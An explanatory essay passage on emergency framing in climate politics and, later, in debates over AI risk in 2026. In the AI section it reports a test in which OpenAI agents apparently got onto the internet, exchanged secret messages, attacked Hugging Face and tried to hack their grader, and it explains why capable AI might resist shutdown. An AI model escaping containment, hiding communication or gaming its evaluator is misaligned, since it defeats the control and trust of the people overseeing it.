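A declaration may give policies some protection, because repealing it requires a public debate. More than 20 people asked to speak at the meeting in North Northamptonshire, and protesters planned to gather outside. But this kind of public interest had not saved the 2030 target. IEMA had warned that emergency commitments would be diluted as political attention moved to shorter-term concerns, unless they had strong leadership, clear planning and enough long-term funding. Newcastle-under-Lyme had still not replaced its bin lorries seven years after declaring an emergency, so a new majority could save money just by cancelling the plan, whereas electric lorries already in use would have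 been harder to get rid of.

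## Does emergency politics narrow policy or endanger democracy?

Mike Hulme's 2019 essay against declaring climate emergencies contains two warnings that readers often treat as one. He expects an emergency to make governments pursue one target and neglect everything else, and to tempt them to bypass democracy. Either could happen without the other. For example, a parliament can vote freely for a climate policy that ignores everything but carbon, and a president with emergency powers can pursue many aims at once.

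### One number for everything

In Issues in Science and Technology, Hulme calls this narrowing of policy "hitting the carbon numbers". Carbon emissions are a proxy for global temperature, which is a proxy for regional weather, which is a proxy for how well people live. But how well people live also depends on wages, schools, hospitals and much else. A government that watches only emissions may not notice the harm it does in pursuing net zero.

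One of Hulme's examples is the French carbon tax. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron dropped a planned increase after weeks of protest by the "yellow vests", many of whom had to drive to work. The tax would have cut emissions, but too many people thought it unfair. Hulme is right that this case shows the danger of ignoring fairness. But the French parliament didn't declare a climate emergency until the following year, so the declaration can't have caused the mistake.

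The CSIRO contributor who replied to Hulme in Issues in Science and Technology describes a similar risk in finance. Regulators encourage companies to disclose climate risks because they want to prevent a financial crisis, not because of the climate emergency itself. Poor people could still lose if financial firms use private models that outsiders can't inspect to pass risks on to them. Policy can evidently become too narrow without anyone declaring an emergency.

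The declarations give mixed evidence. If declaring an emergency reduced policy to reaching net zero by a certain date, most declarations should contain a date. Most British ones did, but few did in the sample from 24 countries. Nearly all of London's declarations left out adaptation, which is the sort of omission Hulme predicts. But blaming the emergency for this would require evidence that the boroughs paid more attention to floods before they declared one.

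Hulme suggests two remedies. The first is for governments to declare several emergencies at once, so that no single one dominates. Durham's council came close to this when it declared a "care emergency", but it rescinded its climate emergency at the same meeting. The second, which Hulme prefers, is to broaden the climate emergency to include many goals. Hulme proposes the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which cover problems including poverty, sanitation and inequality. Having more goals makes it easier to form coalitions. For example, a councillor who wants cleaner air and one who wants cheaper travel can both vote for electric buses.

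The Sustainable Development Goals comprise 17 goals with 169 targets, so almost any government can find one that it is meeting. The goals also have a deadline, 2030, and in 2024 the UN reported that only 17 per cent of the targets were on track. A long list keeps neglected problems from being forgotten, but it puts little pressure on anyone to solve them.

The Wisconsin professor accepts that an emergency could crowd out other aims but thinks the risk is "worth facing", because going slowly is riskier. The Cold War, the oil crises of the 1970s and the War on Terror all absorbed enormous resources, but none was a society's only objective. These examples are a good answer to the fear that cutting carbon would displace every other aim, but a weaker one to Hulme's more modest claim that other concerns would lose some money and attention.

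### What hurry does to a decision

Emergency thinking can also make gradual plans look useless. In *Climate Code Red*, David Spratt and Philip Sutton argued that "staged" solutions, spread over several decades, were no longer adequate because Arctic sea ice had reached or passed a tipping point. Hodder and Martin (2009), in *Climate crisis?*, note that some Arctic specialists were then predicting the loss of all summer sea ice before 2013. Vicki Pope of Britain's Met Office replied that the recent melting might mostly reflect natural variability on top of global warming. More than a decade after 2013, the Arctic still had summer ice. The forecast was a poor reason to give up on every slower plan, though there were other good reasons to cut emissions quickly.

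Research on time pressure gives some reason to expect such mistakes. In *What do we mean when we say climate change is urgent?*, Wilson and Orlove (2019) reviewed studies from several fields and found that creativity and motivation tend to be highest under moderate time pressure, when people set goals and reach them. With very little pressure, a task doesn't hold their attention. With a lot, stress distracts them, and they spend part of their mental effort checking their progress.

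Hurried people also rely more on rules of thumb, and some evidence suggests they take more risks. In bargaining experiments they reach agreement less efficiently. But in games where everyone gains from coordinating, time pressure generally makes people cooperate more.

These results are hard to apply to governments. People in a typical laboratory experiment have seconds or minutes to choose between two options, whereas a minister with a target for 2050 has time to commission studies and change her mind. Wilson and Orlove found little research that directly tests climate decisions. They also argue that an emergency frame can close down democratic debate and make large technical solutions seem inevitable, but they base this mainly on other scholars' arguments, not experiments. The upside-down U also partly supports the campaigners, who could say governments spent thirty years under too little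 pressure.

### Geoengineering in case of emergency

Solar geoengineering is the technical solution that worries these critics most. It is attractive in an emergency because it could work quickly. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles cooled the world by about half a degree within roughly a year, which no cut in emissions could do. Some people have therefore proposed keeping solar geoengineering ready for use if the climate approaches a tipping point. Wilson and Orlove cite a 2011 report by the US Government Accountability Office on the need for a way to tell when a "climate emergency" has begun.

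*Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* (Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues, 2015) rejects this argument, saying that current proposals "do not come close" to addressing the complex and contested nature of possible climate emergencies. Its seven authors included Tim Lenton, who later helped write the formula for urgency, and Hulme. Evidently, people who disagree about whether climate change is an emergency can agree that an emergency would not justify geoengineering.

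In a solo paper, *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering*, Joshua Horton (2015), another of the seven, calls the evidence for tipping-point emergencies "contested and unsettled". This matters because someone would have to recognize the emergency in time. Nobody knows how much warming would make the Atlantic currents collapse, for example, so nobody knows when to start geoengineering. Reflecting sunlight also can't quickly cool the deep water that melts some Antarctic glaciers from below.

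This doesn't rule out every use of geoengineering. A government might want to reflect a little sunlight for several decades to lower the peak of a temperature overshoot. It could argue for this as ordinary policy, with time for public debate and international talks. Arguing for it as an emergency measure is worse because that delays the decision until there is no time for either.

### Six months to save the world

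Hodder and Martin believe crisis thinking also damages the movements that adopt it. Their main example is the campaign against nuclear weapons. In mid-1980 the campaigner Helen Caldicott told audiences that they had "six months to save the world", meaning they had to stop Ronald Reagan from winning the presidential election. Reagan won and no nuclear war followed, but the movement kept growing, and millions of people marched in 1982. Less than ten years later, most peace organizations had shrunk to a few core campaigners, although the United States and Russia could still kill tens of millions of people.

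Hodder and Martin blame a habit of treating nuclear war as all or nothing. Campaigners demanded quick action from governments but did little to build organizations that could last. They also didn't prepare for a limited nuclear war, in which a few bombs might kill a million people and leave the rest of the world to decide what to do next. Hodder and Martin compare the campaigners to a fire brigade that warns people about fires but never practises putting one out.

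A kinder explanation for the movement's decline is that many people may have stopped protesting because the danger had fallen, perhaps partly through their own efforts. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap the missiles that many Europeans had protested against, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now.

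In 2009 Hodder and Martin also asked whether climate campaigners would be just as active in five or ten years. Ten years later the climate movement was larger than ever and was calling climate change an "emergency". Their warning that campaigning might not last looks more justified now that new emergency declarations have almost stopped.

They also object to the effect on democracy inside the movement. Activists who demand the most ambitious targets can accuse everyone else of selling out, and dismiss open argument as a luxury when the future is at stake. The critics think hearing different views matters more when the problem is important. They also expect that if governments impose climate policy on a reluctant public, a backlash will later undo it.

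### Putting democracy on hold

A few writers have openly suggested suspending or replacing democracy to deal with climate change. In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australians David Shearman and Joseph Wayne Smith argued that liberal democracy could not cope with the environmental crisis and that experts should rule instead. James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, told The Guardian in 2010 that climate change might be as severe as a war and that it might be necessary "to put democracy on hold for a while".

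Two years later, Lovelock said he had been alarmist about how fast the climate would change. In a democracy, a scientist who changes his mind can say so publicly, and voters can change the policy. If experts had taken power because of his earlier forecast, they would have had a strong reason to ignore his later one.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga made a more careful argument in the American Political Science Review in 2022. Most theorists judge whether a government is legitimate by whether it respects democracy and basic rights. Mittiga adds a more basic test, which is whether it keeps people safe. A government can usually meet both tests, but in an emergency they can conflict, and he thinks safety then comes first. He argues that many people accepted severe limits on movement and assembly as legitimate during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that climate change threatens more lives, so it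 could justify authoritarian measures too. His examples include barring people with close ties to polluting industries from public office, and letting a special body overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

Mittiga does not recommend authoritarian power as a first choice. He concludes that anyone who dislikes the idea should want governments to cut emissions now, before they face a crisis that only such power could resolve.

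The pandemic is a doubtful precedent. In most democracies, elected governments imposed the restrictions, courts could review them, and voters could remove the ministers responsible. The restrictions also ended. Overturning referendums for thirty years would be a much larger step than closing restaurants for three months, which limits people's freedom but leaves parliament in place.

Mittiga's argument also depends on authoritarian power being necessary, which is very hard to show. Britain, for example, closed its last coal-fired power station under ordinary law. Hulme cites James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how central planners repeatedly failed because the people who suffered from their plans resisted them. An authoritarian ruler also may not care about the climate. Hodder and Martin observe that some governments depend on fossil fuel companies or run large ones themselves,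 and taking power away from voters would not change that.

Emergency politics is more likely to endanger democracy through a programme that begins democratically. Albert quotes Johannes Kester and Benjamin Sovacool's warning that a mobilization with government support but without "broad public acceptance would push towards a police state". Laurence Delina and Mark Diesendorf, who support rapid action, accept that a government could use an emergency to justify intrusive surveillance, and that normal democracy might not return afterwards. Albert adds that a programme lasting decades has to survive many elections, and a government that expects its opponents to cancel it may be tempted to stop them from winning.

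### Two presidents and one law

The United States offers a test of these fears. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare a national emergency and gain access to more than a hundred special powers in other laws. The Act doesn't define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents can do as often as they like. One that Jimmy Carter made about Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress can end an emergency, but in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto.

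In July 2022 several Democratic senators urged President Joe Biden to declare a climate emergency because Senator Joe Manchin had just refused to support their climate bill. Campaigners argued that a declaration would let Biden stop crude oil exports and suspend offshore drilling. Biden called climate change an emergency in a speech but did not formally declare one. A week later Manchin changed his mind, and in August Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. No emergency power could have provided the law's hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits.

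President Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, when the United States was already producing more oil than any country in history. His order told federal agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects, and defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but not wind or solar. In April the Interior Department announced that environmental reviews that could take two years would now take 28 days at most. A group of states sued, arguing that there was no emergency, and the Senate rejected a resolution to end the emergency by 52 votes to 47.

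Opponents of emergency powers had long warned that a power used for one cause would soon be used for another. When Trump planned in 2019 to declare an emergency to build a border wall, the Republican senator Marco Rubio objected that a later president might do the same for climate change. Trump later declared an emergency to support fossil fuels, although Biden had never declared one for climate change.

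This counts against the simplest form of the warning, that campaigners can keep emergency powers from their opponents by not using them. Biden's restraint didn't stop Trump from using those powers. But a climate emergency declared in 2022 would have given Trump a precedent for using the law to change energy policy, and he could have cancelled it on his first day. Ordinary legislation was only somewhat safer, since Congress repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act's support for clean energy in 2025. People who fear abuse of emergency powers have more to gain from a stricter National Emergencies Act than from milder climate slogans, and a stricter Act would also matter if a president declared an emergency over AI.

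### Emergencies from below

Albert thinks critics overlook what the political theorist Andreas Kalyvas calls "extraordinary politics", a period in which large numbers of people organize outside the usual institutions and change the rules by which a country is run. This can give more power to citizens, whereas a state of emergency gives more to the executive. Albert counts Extinction Rebellion as an example of extraordinary politics. The group asked the government to declare an emergency and cut emissions fast, but it also demanded a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people chosen by lot would decide how to make the cuts.

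Something like this happened in Britain after the Commons motion. Six parliamentary committees set up Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members spent several weekends in 2020 hearing evidence and voting on topics such as flying and home heating. The assembly gave people without access to ministers a chance to influence policy, and nobody lost any rights. But the government was free to ignore its advice. France had a similar assembly, which grew out of the yellow-vest protests, and its members complained that Macron had watered down many of their proposals.

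Albert admits that his best case is unlikely. It would need worsening disasters, an energy crisis and a far stronger protest movement all at once. Even then, a government in a hurry would have to decide what to do about villagers who oppose a wind farm, or communities near a lithium mine. Letting local people own part of a wind farm might reduce the conflict, but some would remain. An assembly can help with such choices if the government has time to listen.

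### How to judge a particular case

Politicians respond to the word "emergency" in different ways, so its effects are hard to predict from the word alone. McHugh and colleagues describe four paths a policy can take.

| How politicians see climate change | Whom they blame | What they tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency and an opportunity | those who defend the status quo | "treatment policy", which tackles the cause |
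| An emergency that threatens their own plans | nobody in particular | "placebo policy", which eases the pressure on them |
| A future risk, not yet an emergency | few people, to keep support from several parties | gradual policy to reduce the risk |
| Neither | nobody | nothing new |

McHugh and her co-authors give the Green New Deal, a plan by American Democrats for clean energy and social justice, as an example of treatment policy. Canada offers a possible example of a placebo. Its House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 fits the third path. Almost every MP voted for it, more than ten years before Parliament declared an emergency, and it still sets the country's legal limits on emissions.

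A placebo can be hard to distinguish from a treatment that has barely begun, because both may start with a plan but no funding. The four paths also rest on the assumption that everyone is arguing about the same emergency, but Trump took the last path on climate change while treating energy as an emergency and an opportunity.

McHugh and her co-authors also list what usually changes when a government does act in emergency mode. Fewer people make the decisions, the executive gains power over the legislature, and radical measures pass with less scrutiny. Some of these changes outlast the crisis. The paper cites Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who found that American presidents gained power over Congress after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and after the financial crash of 2008. The War on Terror may never have been America's only goal, as the Wisconsin professor says, but it still gave the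 president more power. In Britain, ministers bought medical equipment during the pandemic without open tendering or much parliamentary scrutiny. Hardly any climate emergency declarations have had such effects.

Another way to judge a case is to look at the country as well as the emergency. James Patterson and five colleagues reviewed the political effects of emergency frames in 2021, and Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* summarizes their conclusions. Recognizing an emergency can give new groups a voice, as it did for the school strikers, but it can also deepen political divisions and so help opponents. Faster decisions may save time, or they may deprive politicians of the chance to work out a solution that most people can accept. A government may also treat the symptoms and then quickly return to normal.

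Patterson and his colleagues expect less danger in robust democracies than in highly polarized ones, and the most under authoritarian governments. They did not measure this, but their judgement fits the cases here. Britain's declaration led to an assembly that could only advise. Asking for a national emergency declaration is much more serious in the polarized United States, where the president can use emergency powers and Congress can rarely take them back.

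## Who is calling AI an emergency, and what do critics reply?

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the US Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He was repeating warnings that AI researchers and some heads of AI companies had been making all autumn. They fear that AI could escape human control.

### Why some researchers fear losing control

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably tell what it has learned to aim for. It may have learned to get a high score by any available means instead of doing what they wanted. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running and controls more computers, so a very capable system might resist a shutdown without any malice.

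The problem would get harder if AI took over designing AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each model would help build a better one, perhaps faster than people could test each one. This could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in most intellectual abilities.

These researchers got a real example in July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, over 1,000 agents found a way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. Agents from this swarm attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes that these agents sacrificed themselves for the group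 and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The July attack is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk, because it hurt nobody and, as Amodei accepts, did little economic damage.

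### Earlier warnings

In his influential essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why people might ignore the risks of AI. He began with Latané and Darley's experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke were less likely to report it when others didn't react. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because nobody looks foolish for leaving once it rings. He argued that AGI would have no such alarm, because even experts close to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright, for example, thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he achieved it two years later.

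In March 2023 Elon Musk and other technologists signed an open letter asking for an immediate pause in developing more powerful AI. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology. The statement did not give a date, propose a policy or mention an emergency.

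In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in those years, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. Michael Mann makes the same objection to climate "doomism". Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. But by September 2026 he had decided that the industry needed to slow down.

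### The autumn of 2026

Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. The science writer Philip Ball reports in Prospect that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Hinton called this "not unreasonable". The estimate is a personal judgement, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate it.

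Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's posts drew so much attention, since Hinton and others had been giving the same warning for years. Yudkowsky's essay suggests one explanation, which is that the posts may have made it more acceptable to be alarmed in public, even though they contained little new evidence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to hosting the evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". President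 Trump rejected slowing down because he thought it would help China.

On 30 November both companies made further announcements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a possible law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would also take some steps without a law, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build the next ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

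The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What Sanders asked for

Two days later Sanders said that AI "demands immediate and bold action from Congress". He wanted legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had announced such a bill with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September, and its main provisions would

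- ban anyone from developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has set safety rules
- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with the "corporate death penalty"
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

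The three proposals are further apart than their shared language of danger suggests.

| | Advanced AI | Superintelligence and self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | pause until the agency has rules | permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Amodei | keep building, but more slowly | a wait before each new model helps build its successors |
| OpenAI | keep building | limits on superintelligence relative to people |

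Sanders's speech triggered no legal power, because only a president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. No vote followed the speech, and his bill had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. The British House of Commons did more when it passed its climate motion in 2019, because the motion committed the House as a body, whereas Sanders spoke only for himself. He plans to bring the bill back in January, when the Democrats will control both chambers.

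Some of the coverage reported this inaccurately. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* has a subheading saying he called on Trump to act, but it quotes him appealing to Congress. His "Mr President" is how senators usually address whoever is presiding over the Senate. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models, but Anthropic had only delayed one.

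Sanders said he understands that some people will call him "an alarmist", but he "would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

### Is he crying wolf?

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that Sanders invoked no emergency powers. But it warns that if he calls the present situation an emergency, people may not listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack. It lists earlier fears that came to little, including the Y2K computer bug and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 and that now looks basic.

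Shinichiro Asayama and his co-authors made a similar objection to climate deadlines. Sanders gave no date, saying only that AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". The objection fits Coxon better, because people could easily turn "by the end of the decade" into a deadline of 2030, as they did with the IPCC's findings.

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10 per cent. Humanity will probably survive even if he is right, so an uneventful 2036 wouldn't prove him wrong, though people may well remember his estimate as a failed prophecy. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with temperature readings every year, but a forecast of extinction can't be checked that way.

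The list of old fears is also weaker evidence than it looks. Y2K passed quietly partly because programmers had spent years fixing the bug, so the warning was not a false alarm. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who thinks the talk of extinction is exaggerated, gives a similar list for GZERO Media, from scribes who smashed printing presses to fears about radio and television. Both lists leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos.

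Sanders could reply that the emergency has already begun. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited the British prime minister as saying that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. He also said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system. These examples are close to what Cato itself would call an emergency. His other examples, disruptions to air travel, banking and email, support his case only if AI caused them.

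Cato's second argument is that people who would rather be "safe than sorry" assume little is lost by waiting, when a pause could also prevent the best outcomes. AI already helps people respond to natural disasters and find cooling towers likely to harbour Legionnaires' disease. Critics of rapid emissions cuts also worry about what would be lost, but a country that closes a coal plant can get electricity from wind or the sun, and nothing obvious would replace the benefits of an AI system that nobody built. Still, Sanders wants to pause the development of more advanced systems, so people could presumably keep using the tools Cato mentions.

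### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Ball objects to the warnings' focus on a machine that could eliminate humanity. He considers AI dangerous already, because it spreads false information, displaces workers, uses a great deal of energy and concentrates power in a few companies. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks that regulations built around "a future fantasy" would make people "lose sight of where the real power lies".

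Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, made a milder version of the argument in 2023. He wrote that people too often equate the risks of AI with those of superintelligence, even though unreliable systems in wide use could do great harm first. But he also took the long-term risks seriously and had signed that year's letter asking for a pause.

This resembles Mike Hulme's fear that a climate emergency would push aside other problems, AI among them. But Hulme accepts that people are warming the planet and disputes how much priority that should get, whereas Ball doubts that the threat of superintelligence is real. If Ball is right, any attention the threat gets is wasted.

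The competing problems are also more closely related in AI than in climate policy, because present and future harms from AI come from the same companies and one regulator could deal with both. Sanders raised both, speaking about jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democracy before he turned to extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did not find that warnings about extinction distracted the public from present harms. But Ball could answer that he is more concerned about what legislators write into law, and the provisions Sanders has publicized are mostly about advanced AI.

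Ball also asks who counts as an expert. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that journalists treat people from the industry with awe and put its critics in a "sceptics box". This problem has no real parallel in the campaign for climate emergency declarations, because the scientists who supported it did not make the product they were warning about.

### Is doom a sales pitch?

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks warnings of extinction help to sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that companies seeking vast investment need people to believe their product is extraordinarily powerful, and an AI that could destroy civilization will seem able to handle everyday tasks like answering emails. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but Serazio thinks a sincere warning can still work as advertising,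 "intentional or not".

Bremmer suggests another motive. AI companies are struggling to finance and build enough data centres, so a slower race would suit them.

Opponents of climate policy have long made a similar charge, that scientists exaggerate global warming to win research grants. But climate scientists don't sell fossil fuels, and the oil companies that do mostly played the danger down. Exxon's own scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on it. AI executives are unusual in calling their own product a possible threat to humanity, which people can take as a boast about its power or an admission that it is dangerous.

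Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, says of the warnings, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." He argues that they encourage politicians to hold hearings and demand pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. He calls the percentages guesswork, but believes that many people in Silicon Valley are sincerely afraid. He also notes that whistleblowers can gain book deals and podcast appearances, but doesn't think this invalidates what they say.

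Sanders's speech supports Kantrowitz. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, the senator quoted Hubinger's statement that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He used it to argue for a bill that could send AI developers to prison. A company would be very unlikely to plan that as publicity.

The evidence from the stock market is inconclusive. Kantrowitz expected the warnings to hurt the companies' plans to go public, yet Anthropic had a record-breaking debut on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares fell below their initial price the following week, then rose about 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused.

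Even a proven profit motive would not show that the danger is imaginary, but it would be a reason to give more weight to people with less to gain financially. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he still thinks the risk of extinction is significant.

### Do the companies act as if they believed it?

Other critics take the danger seriously and accuse Anthropic of doing far too little about it. In September the Swedish writer Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

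Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that point by at most 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by at most 360 to 540 days. The delay could be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's defense of the other delay, to pretraining. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

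Leon Gibbs made the same kind of complaint about North Northamptonshire's distant climate target, but he wanted the council to drop the word "emergency", whereas Häggström wants the companies to stop developing AI. An AI company also has an excuse that the council lacked. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals could carry on and overtake it, while a council that cuts its emissions doesn't cause its neighbours to emit more.

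Outsiders also can't easily check what Anthropic has done. The Tech Trenches post observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Its author believes some delay happened, because Anthropic told investors about it in an October filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Many British councils' climate targets were just as hard to check. Embedded evaluators could help check Anthropic's promises if they are free to publish what they find.

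## What do alarming messages about AI do to the public and to people working on it?

Critics such as Philip Ball fear that talk of extinction makes people pay less attention to the harm AI already does. Two political scientists have tested whether this happens among the public, and campaigners have tested which warnings about AI make people want to act. There is much less research on people who work on AI risk, although they probably hear more of these warnings than anyone else.

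### Do warnings of extinction distract the public?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the opening of its story. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so all three sets had the same style.

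Participants then rated existential risks and immediate ones, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate risks, participants who read such warnings should have rated those risks lower than the control group did.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
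| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

(Each number is the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks effects that were still significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.)

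The extinction headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their answer. Five of the six estimates for immediate harm also rose, but only one rose clearly.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. The critics predict such a fall, and it only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran the third and largest experiment partly to check the earlier results, and the fall did not recur. The estimate there was +0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, judging by its p-value, so a real fall of up to about 0.2 points is still possible.

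In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. Her experiments with Gilardi, like those on climate labels, measured only immediate reactions. They did not test how people divide budgets or draft laws.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis that also considers politics, finds little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside such talk. In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at Britain's AI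 safety summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects closely related to extinction, and only one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness.

Neither example shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that such warnings distract individuals, but considers it an open question whether they distract institutions and regulators or divert funding. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

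### Which warnings make people want to act?

A warning can fail to make people act even if it doesn't reduce their other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling.

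Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and extinction did worst, with extinction last. But in focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Making people choose between messages is useful because they may otherwise call every one important. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages could come last and still be more persuasive than no message at all. The study also didn't test whether people would act on their choices, for example by signing a petition. Three messages are very few to represent a theme, and mental health did badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate their result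 when they write in the abstract that extinction did worst "across all demographics", since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

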